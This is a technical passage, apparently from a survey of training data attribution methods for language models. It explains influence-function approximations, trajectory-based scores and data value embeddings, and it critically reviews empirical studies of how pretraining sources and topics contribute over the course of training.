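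1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values. Unlike the Hessian of a neural network, $G$ never has negative eigenvalues. To estimate it for a language model, researchers compute gradients with next tokens that the model itself samples, in place of the real ones.
2. Treat the layers as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer.
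3. Within a layer, each entry of a gradient is an input times an error signal, as in the ghost dot-product. If the inputs and the error signals vary independently, the block factorises into two covariance matrices, one for each. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries replace a block of a trillion.
4. Find the principal axes of the two small matrices, combine them into a million axes for the layer, and measure the average squared gradient along each one. Inverting the block then only requires dividing by these million numbers.

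The last step, the eigenvalue correction, reduces the error from assuming independence by using the measured size of the gradients along each axis instead of the size that the factorisation implies. The approximation still ignores connections between layers. The Anthropic team also applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and held the attention layers fixed. If a source mainly changed how the model attends to earlier text, its score would leave out much of the effect.

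Once the inverse has been dealt with, the main bottleneck is computing the training gradients. Computing one for every sequence in the corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, so the team searched only a fraction of the corpus. In some experiments, they searched the 10,000 sequences whose words best matched the query. Scoring a whole source is easier because, as with checkpoint scores, a random sample of its gradients is enough.

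Gradient projection reduces the storage needed to keep individual gradients. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) project the inputs and error signals of each layer into a smaller space before multiplying them, so they never compute the full gradient. They calculate that for a model with 8 billion parameters and projected gradients of about 4,000 numbers, the projection matrices take about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for an ordinary projection. On Llama 3 8B and a dataset of a billion tokens, their method processed data up to 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC. The stored gradients can be reused for any number of later test sets, but only for one checkpoint. A curve over all 154 Pythia checkpoints would need a separate set of gradients and a separate curvature estimate for each one.

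### Damping

In practice, researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the curvature matrix $G$ and invert $G + \lambda I$. Without this damping, they would divide by an eigenvalue near zero in any direction where the training loss is almost flat, which would produce an enormous predicted movement.

Choe and colleagues show that damping of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the contribution of a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by $\lambda_i / (\lambda_i + \lambda)$. A direction with an eigenvalue of $100\lambda$ keeps 99% of its contribution, and one with an eigenvalue of $\lambda/100$ keeps 1%. Projecting onto the directions with the largest eigenvalues has a similar effect with a sharp cut-off, so they argue that projection does little harm.

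Bae and colleagues interpret damping as a penalty on the distance between the new parameters and the old ones. With this penalty, the estimate resembles the result of retraining from the trained model for a limited number of steps. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore partly determines what the formula estimates. When $\lambda$ is very large, $G$ has little effect, and the formula reduces to the gradient alignment divided by $\lambda$, with no correction for curvature.

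### What the formula means before convergence

The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, that training has reached it, and that the change in the data is small enough for a linear approximation to hold. Large language models don't meet the first two conditions, because many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well and developers stop training long before the gradient reaches zero. Removing a large source also violates the third condition.

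Bae and colleagues split the gap between the formula's estimate and the result of retraining without an example into five parts. Most of the gap arises because retraining starts from scratch instead of from the trained model, damping limits how far the parameters move, and the original model has not converged. The other two parts, the straight-line approximation and the inexact inverse, produced errors at least ten times smaller in most networks. A more accurate inverse therefore does little to bring the estimate closer to the retraining result.

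The formula better matches a target called the proximal Bregman response function. This function starts from the current parameters, whether or not training has converged, and changes the weight of the chosen data while penalizing both changes in the model's outputs on the training data and movement of the parameters. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss–Newton formula as the exact influence for this target. The formula is exact only for the slope of the response with respect to the data's weight, so extrapolating to the removal of a whole source still adds an error.

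This gives the score a meaning at any checkpoint, as an estimate of how the test loss would respond to such an adjustment of the model at that point. It does not describe how the source got the model there. The worked example makes the difference plain:

| After step | A, accounting | A, removal | A, group influence | B, accounting | B, removal | B, group influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
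| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.00 | 0 | 0 | 30.00 |
| 2 | 26.70 | 20.81 | 7.12 | 14.31 | 8.53 | 6.61 |
| 5 | 29.94 | 11.49 | −0.38 | 18.62 | 4.15 | 1.57 |
| 17 | 26.62 | −0.50 | −0.75 | 22.87 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
| 200 | −28.3 | 1.50 | −0.75 | 77.8 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Before the first step, neither source has changed the parameter, so both removal effects are zero. Group influence is at its highest, because both sources have large gradients that point towards the test optimum. The curve of group influence over checkpoints shows how sensitive each successive model is to a source, so a falling curve would be poor evidence that the source's past training had come to matter less to the model.

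The effect of removing a source also depends heavily on when training stops. A run on B alone rises slowly towards 12 and passes the test optimum at step 17. Removing A lowers the test loss by 0.50 if training stops there, but raises it by 1.50 if training continues to the end.

Language models may also change in ways that no local calculation can predict. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* warns that influence functions would probably miss it when complex circuits form or a model's internal representations reorganise on a large scale. This is a serious gap when measuring the contribution of early training data, which may matter mainly because it makes such changes possible.

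### Following each push to the end of the run

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) drops the requirement that training converge by defining removal through the training run itself. It compares the original run with one that has the same starting parameters and batches but leaves out one example's gradient wherever it would appear. The two runs can be compared at every step. The missing example is not replaced, so the other gradients in its batch produce a shorter step.

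Suppose the two runs differ by a small displacement $d_t$. At the next step, the batch's gradient differs by roughly its Hessian times $d_t$, which changes the displacement to

$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t) \, d_t$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the summed loss on the batch. Applying this at every later step gives the estimated effect of removing example $z$ from step $t$ on the test loss at the end of the run:

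$$\eta_t \, \nabla L(w_T)^{\top} \Big[ \prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k) \Big] \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

Without the product in brackets, this would be close to the first-order accounting score, except that it uses the test gradient from the end of the run instead of from step $t$. The estimate for a whole source is the sum of the estimates for all its examples over all the steps that used them.

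In the worked example, the Hessian of each batch is 4, so each later step multiplies a push by 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. After ten steps, only 0.6% of a push is left. Over the first two steps, B pushes $w$ by 1.2 and then by 0.84. The second step shrinks the first push to 0.72, so the total is 1.56. Multiplying this by the remaining distance to the test optimum, 4.24, gives an estimated removal effect of 6.61, against a true value of 8.53. The estimate is too low partly because the Hessian in the formula still includes B. Without B, each step would multiply a push by 0.7. Group influence also gives 6.61 for B at this step, but this is a coincidence. For A, the trajectory formula gives 11.70 and group influence gives 7.12.

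Hara and colleagues compute the scores by working backwards through the run. They start with the final test gradient, take its dot product with each example's gradient in the last batch, multiply the test gradient by $I - \eta H$, and repeat with the previous batch. One backward pass scores every training example, but this requires storing the parameters from every step. For the smallest Pythia model, at two bytes per parameter, that would take about 20 TB. Each new test set also requires a new pass.

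Data value embeddings, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, remove the dependence on the test set. An example's embedding $e_t(z)$ is everything in the formula except the test gradient. Its dot product with the gradient of any test set gives the score. If they approximate each batch's Hessian by a sum of products of the examples' gradients, the embedding becomes

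$$e_t(z) = \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z) - \eta_t \sum_{k>t} \sum_{z' \in B_k} \big( \nabla \ell(w_k, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z) \big) \, e_k(z')$$

The first term is the change that the example made to the model. The rest of the formula adjusts that change for every later example, in proportion to how similar the two examples' gradients are. An early document about quantum computing keeps most of its influence if it remains one of the few on its subject, but its score shrinks if many similar ones follow, because they would have taught the model much the same things without it. Accounting, by contrast, tends to give the earliest copy the most credit.

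A single running matrix can hold the sum over later examples as the calculation moves back through the run, so the sum takes less computation than it might seem to. Wang and colleagues also store compressed gradients during training, so they do not need the parameters from every step. For a model with 410 million parameters trained on 1% of the Pile, computing the embeddings was about 16 times as fast as preparing the stored gradients for Choe and colleagues' method, and used about the same disk space. The algorithm can also compute embeddings for intermediate checkpoints, so we can track how the influence of the same text changes during training. Adding the embeddings of all the examples in a source would give one vector per source and checkpoint.

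With this approximation, the embeddings may understate sources that change the course of training, especially early on. In a direction where the real Hessian has negative curvature, $I - \eta H$ is greater than 1, so an early push grows as training continues. The approximate matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so at ordinary learning rates pushes can only shrink or stay the same.

Both methods also assume plain gradient descent. Under AdamW, the gradient also changes the running averages that scale later updates, so leaving out an example is no longer the same as subtracting its direct contribution to the update. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) correct this mismatch in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* by removing the example from the gradient and tracking how this changes the averages. The correction brought the scores closer to the results of retraining in all four of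 their settings. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run, so scores for the earliest data are the least reliable.

When a run settles at a minimum, the trajectory formula and group influence agree. In the worked example, B's pushes at the resting point are all 0.3, and what remains of them adds up to 0.3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 0.75, the same as B's pull of 3 divided by the Hessian of 4. The inverse Hessian is, in effect, the sum of an infinite series of fading pushes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version for networks whose training loss has many minima. The proof requires a suitably decaying learning rate and sufficiently fast convergence, and the agreement excludes movement along flat directions. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods rose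 to about 90% late in training. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because both methods extrapolate linearly and can be wrong by the same amount.

### Sampling nearby models

Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) sample many slightly different models around a checkpoint by taking noisy training steps with a pull back towards the checkpoint. For each sampled model, they record the loss on the training and test examples. If the models that do worse on a source also tend to do worse on the test set, the source is helpful. The estimated effect of removing the source is the covariance between the source's summed loss and the test loss. For small changes, this covariance approximates the damped influence formula, but it also captures some effects of higher-order curvature.

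The method works for any differentiable network, including attention layers. It doesn't require fitting a curvature matrix, but every sampled model has to process all the examples under study, so EK-FAC takes less compute when there are many test queries. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that sampling around a deep network is notoriously difficult and may introduce a systematic bias.

Large removals can still be a problem when an estimate avoids the inverse. At the resting point of the worked example, without the extra pull, the covariance is 0.78 for B and −0.66 for A, close to the group influences of 0.75 and −0.75.

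### When the source is most of the data

At the end of the worked example, $w$ has settled at 9 and the test loss is 0.50. With training on A alone, $w$ would settle at 8, and with B alone, at 12. Both values are 2 away from the test optimum and give a loss of 2, so removing either source raises the loss by 1.50. The two removal effects add up to 3, far less than the fall of 49.50 that accounting divided between the sources, because either source alone could have produced most of that fall.

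Group influence predicts +0.75 for removing B, which is half the truth, and −0.75 for removing A, which has the wrong sign. Two errors are responsible, and Koh and colleagues separate them with a more careful estimate called a Newton step. It takes the removed source's curvature out of the Hessian before inverting:

| Source removed | Group influence | With the source's curvature taken out | With the test loss's curvature as well | True effect |
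|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| A | −0.75 | −3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

B supplies one quarter of the training loss's curvature. Its examples help hold $w$ in place, so removing them moves $w$ further than the formula predicts, by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/4), or 4/3. A supplies three quarters, so its factor is 4. When A is removed, the formula predicts that $w$ moves from 9 to 9.75, but training on B alone would move it to 12. The test loss falls until $w$ reaches 10, then rises. For A, correcting only the first error, the underestimated movement, makes the estimate worse because it extends the same downward slope over a longer distance.

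The small-change assumption fails for a source that makes up most of the data, because the formula relies on the remaining data to keep the model's parameters from moving far, and little data remains. If each source's share of the curvature equaled its share of the bytes, the factor would be only 1.22 for Pile-CC and 1.02 for Wikipedia in the Pile, but 10 for a crawl that made up 90% of a mixture.

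Real sources don't share curvature so evenly. GitHub is a small part of the Pile but probably supplies most of the curvature in directions that affect only code, so the factor could be large in those directions. Near-copies cause a related problem, because removing two nearly identical crawls together may have a large effect, but an additive score can only predict the sum of the small effects of removing each one alone. Koh and colleagues construct cases in which the formula and the Newton step have opposite signs, though they found much better agreement on real datasets with simple models.

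The −0.75 for A is correct for the reweighting question. Reducing A's weight slightly lowers the test loss, which keeps falling until two thirds of A's weight is gone, when the two sources balance and $w$ reaches 10. The loss then rises, returning to its original 0.50 when eight ninths of the weight is gone and reaching 2 only when A is removed entirely. Group influence is better suited to adjusting a mixture a little at a time, as TiKMiX does during pretraining, than to deciding whether to drop its largest source.

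## What per-source scores show over real training runs

Researchers have scored how much training data contributes at different points in real language model training runs. They all found that contributions change as training goes on, but their scores measure different things, and they disagree about which text matters early and which matters late.

### GPT-2 and one passage of mathematics

Wang and colleagues used second-order accounting scores to plot curves for the 16 Pile sources in the GPT-2 run, which trained a 124-million-parameter model for 500,000 steps. The curves cover the first 10,000 steps, or about 164 million tokens. A Pythia model is trained on that many tokens in 78 steps.

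The test set was a single mathematics passage about reducing the size of certain matrix problems. ArXiv's score was much higher than any other source's, and its share of the total far exceeded its share of the Pile. Wang and colleagues expected this because ArXiv is full of mathematics, physics and computer science papers. However, their project page lists ArXiv as the source of the test passage, so the passage shares those papers' notation and way of marking citations as well as their subject.

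One high-scoring training text suggests that format affects the scores. It describes interactions between mesons, a type of subatomic particle, and has little to do with matrices, but it uses similar symbols and the same citation format. A low-scoring text consists of local news headlines from San Diego. Testing on held-out mathematics from textbooks or web forums would help separate the effect of subject from the effect of format.

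Wang and colleagues found similar evidence when they took held-out text from each source and measured how often the 1,000 highest-scoring training texts came from that source. For ArXiv, the accounting score reached 50 on their scale, while BM25, a search method that only compares word frequencies, reached 44.8. Shared vocabulary seems to be enough to identify most of the ArXiv text that the gradient-based score identifies.

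The percentage chart leaves out sources with negative totals, which can distort the percentages for the rest. Suppose ArXiv's total is 6, GitHub's is 4 and Pile-CC's is −5. The test loss has fallen by 5, so ArXiv's total is larger than the whole fall, but the chart would show it as 60%. Percentages also tend to level off during training because each step is a smaller share of a growing total. Wang and colleagues attribute the stable later percentages to the amount of mathematics in each source, which may be right, but the curves would probably flatten anyway.

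Pile-CC's score was positive for the first few steps, soon turned negative and then approached zero. Wang and colleagues infer that general text teaches the model grammar and common knowledge at the start, then becomes less relevant as the model learns specialised subjects. The first part of this explanation is plausible, because a new model has to learn which tokens are common, and almost any English text can help with that. Later, web text may raise the probability of everyday words where the next token should be a mathematical symbol.

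The approach to zero is harder to interpret. The chart of average scores per example apparently covers all the examples used so far, and such an average moves toward zero as the number of examples grows, even if the total stays the same. A total of −5 gives an average of −0.05 after 100 examples and −0.0005 after 10,000. If the total went back to zero, web pages must have started to make positive contributions again, and fading relevance would not easily explain that.

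Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that general text contributes a relatively large amount early in training, whatever the downstream task. Their domain curves use a single test passage from a specialised source, so they can't support a claim about tasks in general. If the test passage were held-out web text, Pile-CC would probably stay useful for the whole run.

Scores can also be wrong because they assume a different optimiser from the one used in training. Ding and colleagues found that scores which assume plain gradient descent have a correlation of only about 0.11 with the true contributions under Adam. Some of this error may cancel when the scores of many examples are added up, but not if it consistently favours one source. This could happen if a source's gradients are concentrated in parameters where gradients are usually large, because Adam shrinks the updates to those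 parameters and the score doesn't account for that.

### Movement towards the final parameters

Nishida and colleagues, in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid choosing a test set. They score a training step by how much closer it brings the parameters to their final values $w_T$:

$$\|w_T - w_t\|^2 - \|w_T - w_{t+1}\|^2$$

This is exact for any optimiser, and the scores of all the steps add up to the squared distance between the first and last parameters. To divide a step among its examples, they assume plain gradient descent, in which example $z$ moves the parameters by $\Delta_z = -\eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$. Its score is then

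$$2\,\Delta_z \cdot (w_T - w_t) - \Delta_z \cdot \sum_{j \in B_t} \Delta_j$$

The first term is positive if the example pushes the parameters towards their final values. The second reduces the score of an example that pushes them in the same direction as the rest of its batch. The formula is the second-order accounting score with the squared distance in place of the test loss.

Computing this at every step would require the parameters from every step. To work from checkpoints alone, Nishida and colleagues use the parameters at the start of each interval and replace the movement of one step with the movement over the whole interval. The two terms combine into twice the dot product of $\Delta_z$ with the vector from the midpoint of the interval's two checkpoints to the final parameters. Every example in the interval therefore uses the same vector, which makes the method simple to apply to a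 finished run.

A training step can move the parameter closer to its final value and still raise the test loss. In the worked example, the parameter ends at 9. The first step takes it from 0 to 3.6, which reduces its squared distance to 9 from 81 to 29.16. If the test loss were lowest at 5 instead of 10, every step after the second would raise the test loss while still reducing the distance to 9. The accounting scores of A and B kept moving apart after training had settled, but this measure gives both sources a score of zero once the parameter rests at 9.

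Nishida and colleagues applied the method to 18 runs with 154 checkpoints each. Six are Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The other 12 belong to the PolyPythias, a set of repeated Pythia runs with different random seeds. Six of these vary both the initial parameters and the order of the data, three vary only the initial parameters, and three vary only the order. For each interval between checkpoints, they sampled examples from the text the model read during that interval.

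In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average score rose until about step 40,000 and then declined. Examples with negative scores, which the team calls opponents, made up about 0–1% of the sample for most of the first 70,000 steps, roughly 6% around step 90,000, and 8–10% near the end. Opponents push the model away from its final parameters, but they don't necessarily raise the test loss. Near the end of a run, the remaining path to those parameters is short and probably depends in part on which batches happen to come last, so updates from useful text can easily point in another direction.

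### From literature to science

To compare kinds of text, Nishida and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort examples into 26 topics, such as "Books and Literature" and "Science". A topic can span several of the Pile's sources, since a scientific text can come from ArXiv, PubMed Central or a web page. In each interval, they drew 100 examples from every topic, ranked all 2,600 by score, and counted how many of each topic's examples fell in the top 5% and the bottom 5%. If topic made no difference, each would have about five of the 130 examples in each group.

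Taking equal samples from each topic prevents common topics from dominating the rankings just because there is more text about them. But the results then don't measure a topic's total contribution, so a rare topic could fill half of the top places even if it changed the model very little.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, science and computing made up a large share of the lowest-scoring 5% during the first half of training. Their share later fell, and literature became more common in that group. In the highest-scoring 5%, the share of STEM topics (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) tended to rise in the later stages. Individual texts fit this pattern. Early in training, formal logic and the markup of a website menu scored low, and an interview transcript scored high. After step 107,000, a passage about a physics simulation scored near the top and a piece of fictional dialogue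 near the bottom.

The shift is less general than the paper's abstract suggests. Among low scorers, it appears in the models with at least 410 million parameters, but in the two smaller models the STEM share of the bottom 5% rises towards the end. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models go through the same phases more slowly and finish training before reaching the later ones. This would explain the difference, but testing it would require training the small models for longer. Among high scorers, the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models behave alike, but the direction of the shift is not the same across all six sizes.

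Repeated runs gave steadier results. When only the initial parameters changed, the topics rose and fell at about the same times. Changing the order of the data preserved the broad pattern but caused somewhat more variation, mostly in the bottom 5% of one run. One 410-million-parameter run looked quite different, but its training had failed, with sudden jumps in the loss. With only three runs per condition, the comparison gives at best a rough idea of the variation.

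The team also checked how much accuracy they lost by using checkpoints. They retrained the 70-million-parameter model over three intervals, saved the parameters at every step, and compared the two versions of the score:

| Interval | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Steps 10,000 to 11,000 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Steps 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

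The approximation is weakest early in training, when the parameters move furthest between checkpoints, so the early results for literature are less well supported than the late results for science. The check also does not account for the optimiser mismatch, which affects both versions of the score equally.

The team also tested how the choice of destination affects the rankings. They replaced the final parameters with those from earlier checkpoints and compared the rankings in five intervals, which started between steps 10,000 and 130,000. With step 140,000 as the destination, the average rank correlation with the original scores was 0.997, so small changes to the destination near the end of the run hardly matter. With step 30,000, the correlation was −0.55. A negative correlation is almost inevitable in that case, because four of the five intervals come after step 30,000 and the direction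 to the destination points backwards in them.

The comparison with test loss is more relevant to contributions. Nishida and colleagues built held-out sets for literature, science, computing and hobbies. At each checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they ranked the same balanced set of training examples by gradient alignment with each held-out set, as TracIn does. Early in training, text on the same topic as the held-out set was heavily overrepresented among the top-ranked examples, especially for science. This pattern became more diffuse later. For the literature and hobbies sets, early STEM text was overrepresented among the lowest-ranked examples.

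These scores did not consistently show the shift from literature to STEM. The shift is evidence about how the parameters moved during training, not evidence that literature lowers test loss early and science lowers it late. On the science test set, scientific text was already the most helpful kind near the start.

Some of the differences between topics may come from how difficult the texts are to predict, a question Nishida and colleagues leave open. They measured how hard each text was for the finished 12-billion-parameter model to predict and divided the texts into five equal groups by difficulty. Halfway through training, the hardest fifth's share of the total score rose from about 20% to 25%, while the easiest fifth's share fell from 20% to 15%. They first rescaled the scores to be positive, so these are not shares of the actual distance.

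### Influence that peaks and changes sign

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, offer a theory of why influence should change during training. It builds on the observation that neural networks often learn in stages, switching fairly suddenly from one way of solving a problem to another. The authors measure influence with the Bayesian influence functions of Kreer and colleagues, which compute the covariance between the losses on two texts across a range of nearby models. A positive covariance means that training on one text helps lower the loss on the other.

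During a transition, the spread contains two kinds of model, old and new. Let $p$ be the share of the new kind, and let $d_i$ and $d_j$ be the amounts by which the average losses on texts $i$ and $j$ fall from the old kind to the new. The covariance of the two losses is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j) = (\text{average covariance within each kind}) + p(1-p)\, d_i d_j$$

The last term is largest when $p$ is one half. Suppose the transition lowers the loss by 2 on one text and by 1 on the other. The term is 0.5 at the midpoint of the transition, but only about 0.1 when 95% of the models are of one kind. If the transition instead raises the loss on the second text by 1, $d_j$ is −1 and the term is −0.5 at the midpoint. Two texts that normally help each other slightly can therefore harm each other for a while. The sign of their effect on each other can also change permanently if the covariances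 within the two kinds of model differ.

Lee and colleagues tested these predictions on a small linear network that learns the features of eight living things. It first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then to make finer distinctions. In the first stage, training on "dog" helps the network with "sparrow", since both are animals. When the network starts to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" begins to hurt its performance on "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" produced similar curves, as did a mathematical derivation. The agreement with retraining is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose the sampling settings that best matched the retrained networks.

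They also left "dog" out for only 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data and measured the loss during that window. Leaving it out raised the loss on "cat" most around pass 3,000 and lowered it most around pass 6,000. The critical window for "sparrow" came earlier, as the hierarchy would suggest. This is strong evidence that timing matters in the toy network, although it concerns immediate effects and not the final loss.

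For language models, the team used a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and grouped tokens by their role in the text, such as opening brackets, closing brackets and the ends of words. One group consists of induction patterns, in which a pair of tokens from earlier in the text occurs again. Some attention heads, called induction heads, learn to predict the second token of the repeated pair by copying it from the earlier one. The average influence between induction tokens began to grow around step 128, peaked at about step 30,000 and then fell. Earlier research had found a similar rise and fall in the Pythia models' induction circuit. At the very start, training on either kind of bracket, opening or closing, helped the model predict the other, but this effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

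The public checkpoints were too sparse to track closely how the induction heads formed, so Lee and colleagues trained another 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They measured influence on random sequences that each appeared twice in a row. Influence rose sharply between the repeated tokens just after the induction heads started to form, but not for tokens in the unrepeated halves.

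In a model with 3 million parameters, they also multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during various 500-step windows. Without this change, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Adding the extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. In the earliest windows, the extra weight delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. All the runs had the same initial parameters and data order, so they isolate the effect of timing but don't show how much the result would vary with a different starting point.

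Brackets and repeated pairs occur in code, papers and web pages, so these results do not provide a curve for any source. The language-model scores are also correlations, which can't be added up to give a share of the fall in loss. The results do show a weakness of cumulative totals, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, positive and negative influence from different stages can cancel in a sum over the run. A source could help a great deal at one point, do equal harm at another, and end with a total near zero.

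### Comparing the studies

| | Wang and colleagues | Nishida and colleagues | Lee and colleagues, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Fall in loss on one ArXiv passage | Movement towards the final parameters | Correlation of losses across nearby models |
| Groups | Sources in the Pile | 26 topics | Classes of token |
| Does a larger group score more? | Yes | No, samples are equal | No, scores are averages |
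| Largest model | 124 million parameters | 12 billion | 14 million |

Wang and colleagues and Nishida and colleagues both report that general text matters first and specialised text later, but they cover different periods of training, so the second result doesn't replicate the first. Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 curves end after as many tokens as 78 Pythia steps, whereas the shift towards science that Nishida and colleagues report takes place over tens of thousands of steps. Nishida and colleagues' topic analysis can hardly cover the earlier period, because it needs 2,600 suitable examples per interval and the first Pythia interval is a single step of 1,024 sequences. When they did use test loss, text on the same topic as the test set had its clearest advantage early on, while Wang and colleagues describe relevant text becoming dominant later.

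The value of late data also depends on the score. In the GPT-2 run, the average contribution per example shrank towards zero as training went on. Wang and colleagues found a different pattern in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model using data value embeddings, which estimate the effect of removing data. The estimated influence on the final loss was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then gradually rose to a high level again.

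These findings are compatible. Late examples lower the loss only a little when the model trains on them, but there is less training afterward that could overwrite or duplicate their effect.

Observing the GPT-2 and Pythia runs cannot show whether early web text was necessary, because each run mixed its sources in roughly constant proportions throughout training. Without Pile-CC, the model might have learned the same common words from ArXiv slightly later. A run that excluded web text from the first thousand steps would show whether it was needed.

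The same goes for the practice of adding more mathematics and code near the end of pretraining. Nishida and colleagues see the shift towards science in their results as empirical support for this practice, but they acknowledge that its effect on performance needs a direct test. In the runs they studied, the learning rate was falling while the model improved, and both affect which examples point towards the final parameters. Adding more science late in training would also change the final parameters, which the method uses to score every example.

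## Whether contribution follows dataset size

Under any additive score, a source's total is the number of its examples that the model trained on, multiplied by their average score. Write $n_s$ for the number of examples from source $s$, $\bar c_s$ for their average score and $C_s$ for the total. The same letters without a subscript stand for all the sources together. Then

$$C_s = n_s \, \bar c_s \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{C_s}{C} = \frac{n_s}{n} \times \frac{\bar c_s}{\bar c}$$

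The second equation splits a source's share of the credit into its share of the examples and its average score relative to the average for the whole mixture. If all examples have the same length, like Pythia's sequences of 2,048 tokens, a source's share of the examples equals its share of the tokens.

If every source had the same average gradient alignment at every step, each source's share of the credit would equal its share of the tokens. Pile-CC would get about 18% of the fall in loss and Wikipedia 1.5%. To match Pile-CC's total, Wikipedia would need an average alignment per token about 12 times as high. When sizes differ this much, totals tend to rise with size even if the averages differ a good deal. A correlation between total and size is therefore poor evidence that large sources contain better text, and the averages should be compared instead.

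In the worked example, source A supplies 75% of the examples and gets 65% of the credit for the first two steps. Its examples contribute an average of 4.45 each, against 7.16 for B's, because each B example moves the model further in the direction that lowers the test loss. The split depends on the interval: after 30 steps, A has only 46% of the credit, though it still supplies 75% of the examples, and by step 200 its total contribution is negative. When a source's average contribution is negative, adding more of its examples raises the test loss further, so dataset size may predict how large a source's effect is but not its direction.

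### Adjusting for size

Dataset size has to mean tokens seen in training, because each pass over a document adds another term to the source's total contribution. The Pile includes ArXiv twice, so dividing ArXiv's total by its token count before duplication would double its apparent contribution per token.

A source's total contribution gives its overall credit, while its average per token shows how useful its text was at the share it had of the training data, though more of the same text might add less. The balanced samples in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* give a third measure, each topic's share of the highest and lowest scores, which depends on how much the topic's scores vary as well as on their average. If two topics have the same average, the one with more varied scores will have more of both the highest and the lowest scores.

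Size also affects removal effects, but with a different baseline. Suppose a second run leaves out source $s$ and trains for the same number of steps, with the other sources filling the gap in proportion. If we ignore how the two runs drift apart, the test loss ends higher by

$$n_s \left( \bar c_s - \bar c_{\text{rest}} \right)$$

where $\bar c_{\text{rest}}$ is the average score of the other sources. With equal averages, the effect is zero however large the source is.

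*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, which uses this kind of retraining, shows how unequal dataset sizes can complicate a comparison between TracIn's scores and retraining effects. On a test set of false answers, the correlation between the two was 0.59 with eight datasets of equal size and 0.08 with datasets of different sizes. With different sizes, the correlation was also lower on a test set of toxic language but slightly higher on one of biased text. The researchers scored a sample of 10,000 examples from every dataset, whether it contained 16,000 or 96,000. One possible explanation for the lower correlations is that the scores reflected averages, while the retraining effects also grew with size.

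### Labelling rules and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues compared group influence with group size in two datasets with natural groups, using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The token-share baseline doesn't apply to group influence, because the influences of all groups add up to zero when a model without a regularisation term is at a minimum of its training loss. If every group had the same average influence, every group would therefore score zero. Koh and colleagues' models had a regularisation term, so the sum need not be exactly zero.

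Each sentence in the first dataset mentions a chemical and a disease, and the model predicts whether the chemical causes the disease. The training labels came from 28 simple rules based on people's written explanations. Each rule either abstains or gives the same answer every time, yes or no. A rule's coverage is the fraction of examples it labels, and its precision is the fraction of those labels that are correct. A rule's influence increased with its coverage but not with its precision, even when Koh and colleagues looked at yes-rules and no-rules separately.

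Class balance explains at least part of this. A rule that labels sentences "yes" makes the model more likely to answer yes, which helps on test sentences where yes is correct and hurts on the others. Both effects grow with the number of sentences the rule labels. Koh and colleagues could see both effects because they scored the two kinds of test sentence separately. The gains and losses would partly cancel in a single total for the whole test set.

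The second dataset, MultiNLI, contains 392,702 pairs of sentences. The model has to decide whether the second sentence agrees with the first, contradicts it or does neither. The 380 crowdworkers who wrote the second sentences averaged about 1,000 each, but one wrote 35,000. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict the worker's influence on the test loss.

It is unclear whether the 35,000 examples helped or hurt. Koh and colleagues report a negative influence for this worker, which under their sign convention would mean that the examples did harm. They also write in their appendix that the worker lowered performance on many genres of text. But in the main text they report that removing the examples and retraining made overall performance worse, which would mean that the examples helped.

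A typical worker also helped on some genres, such as fiction and face-to-face conversation, and hurt on others, such as travel and government writing, or the reverse. These effects partly cancel in a total, so the most prolific workers could have had the largest effects in both directions without any correlation between size and total influence. Koh and colleagues found no correlation within single genres either, but there too some workers had positive scores and others had negative ones. Comparing size with the magnitude of the scores, as they did for the labelling rules, would have been a better test.

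The two results may be compatible. Examples from one rule all push the model towards the same answer, so their effects add up, whereas a crowdworker wrote examples with all three answers, so much of their combined effect probably cancelled out. Neither result transfers easily to language models. The MultiNLI classifier was right only 50.4% of the time, and a stronger model might respond to qualities of the examples that this one could not detect.

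### Diminishing returns

A source's average score usually falls as the model sees more of it. In the worked example, A's examples score 6.56 each in the first step but average 2.00 over the first five steps. The examples don't change, but the model has less left to learn from them, so their gradients shrink, and the test loss also flattens.

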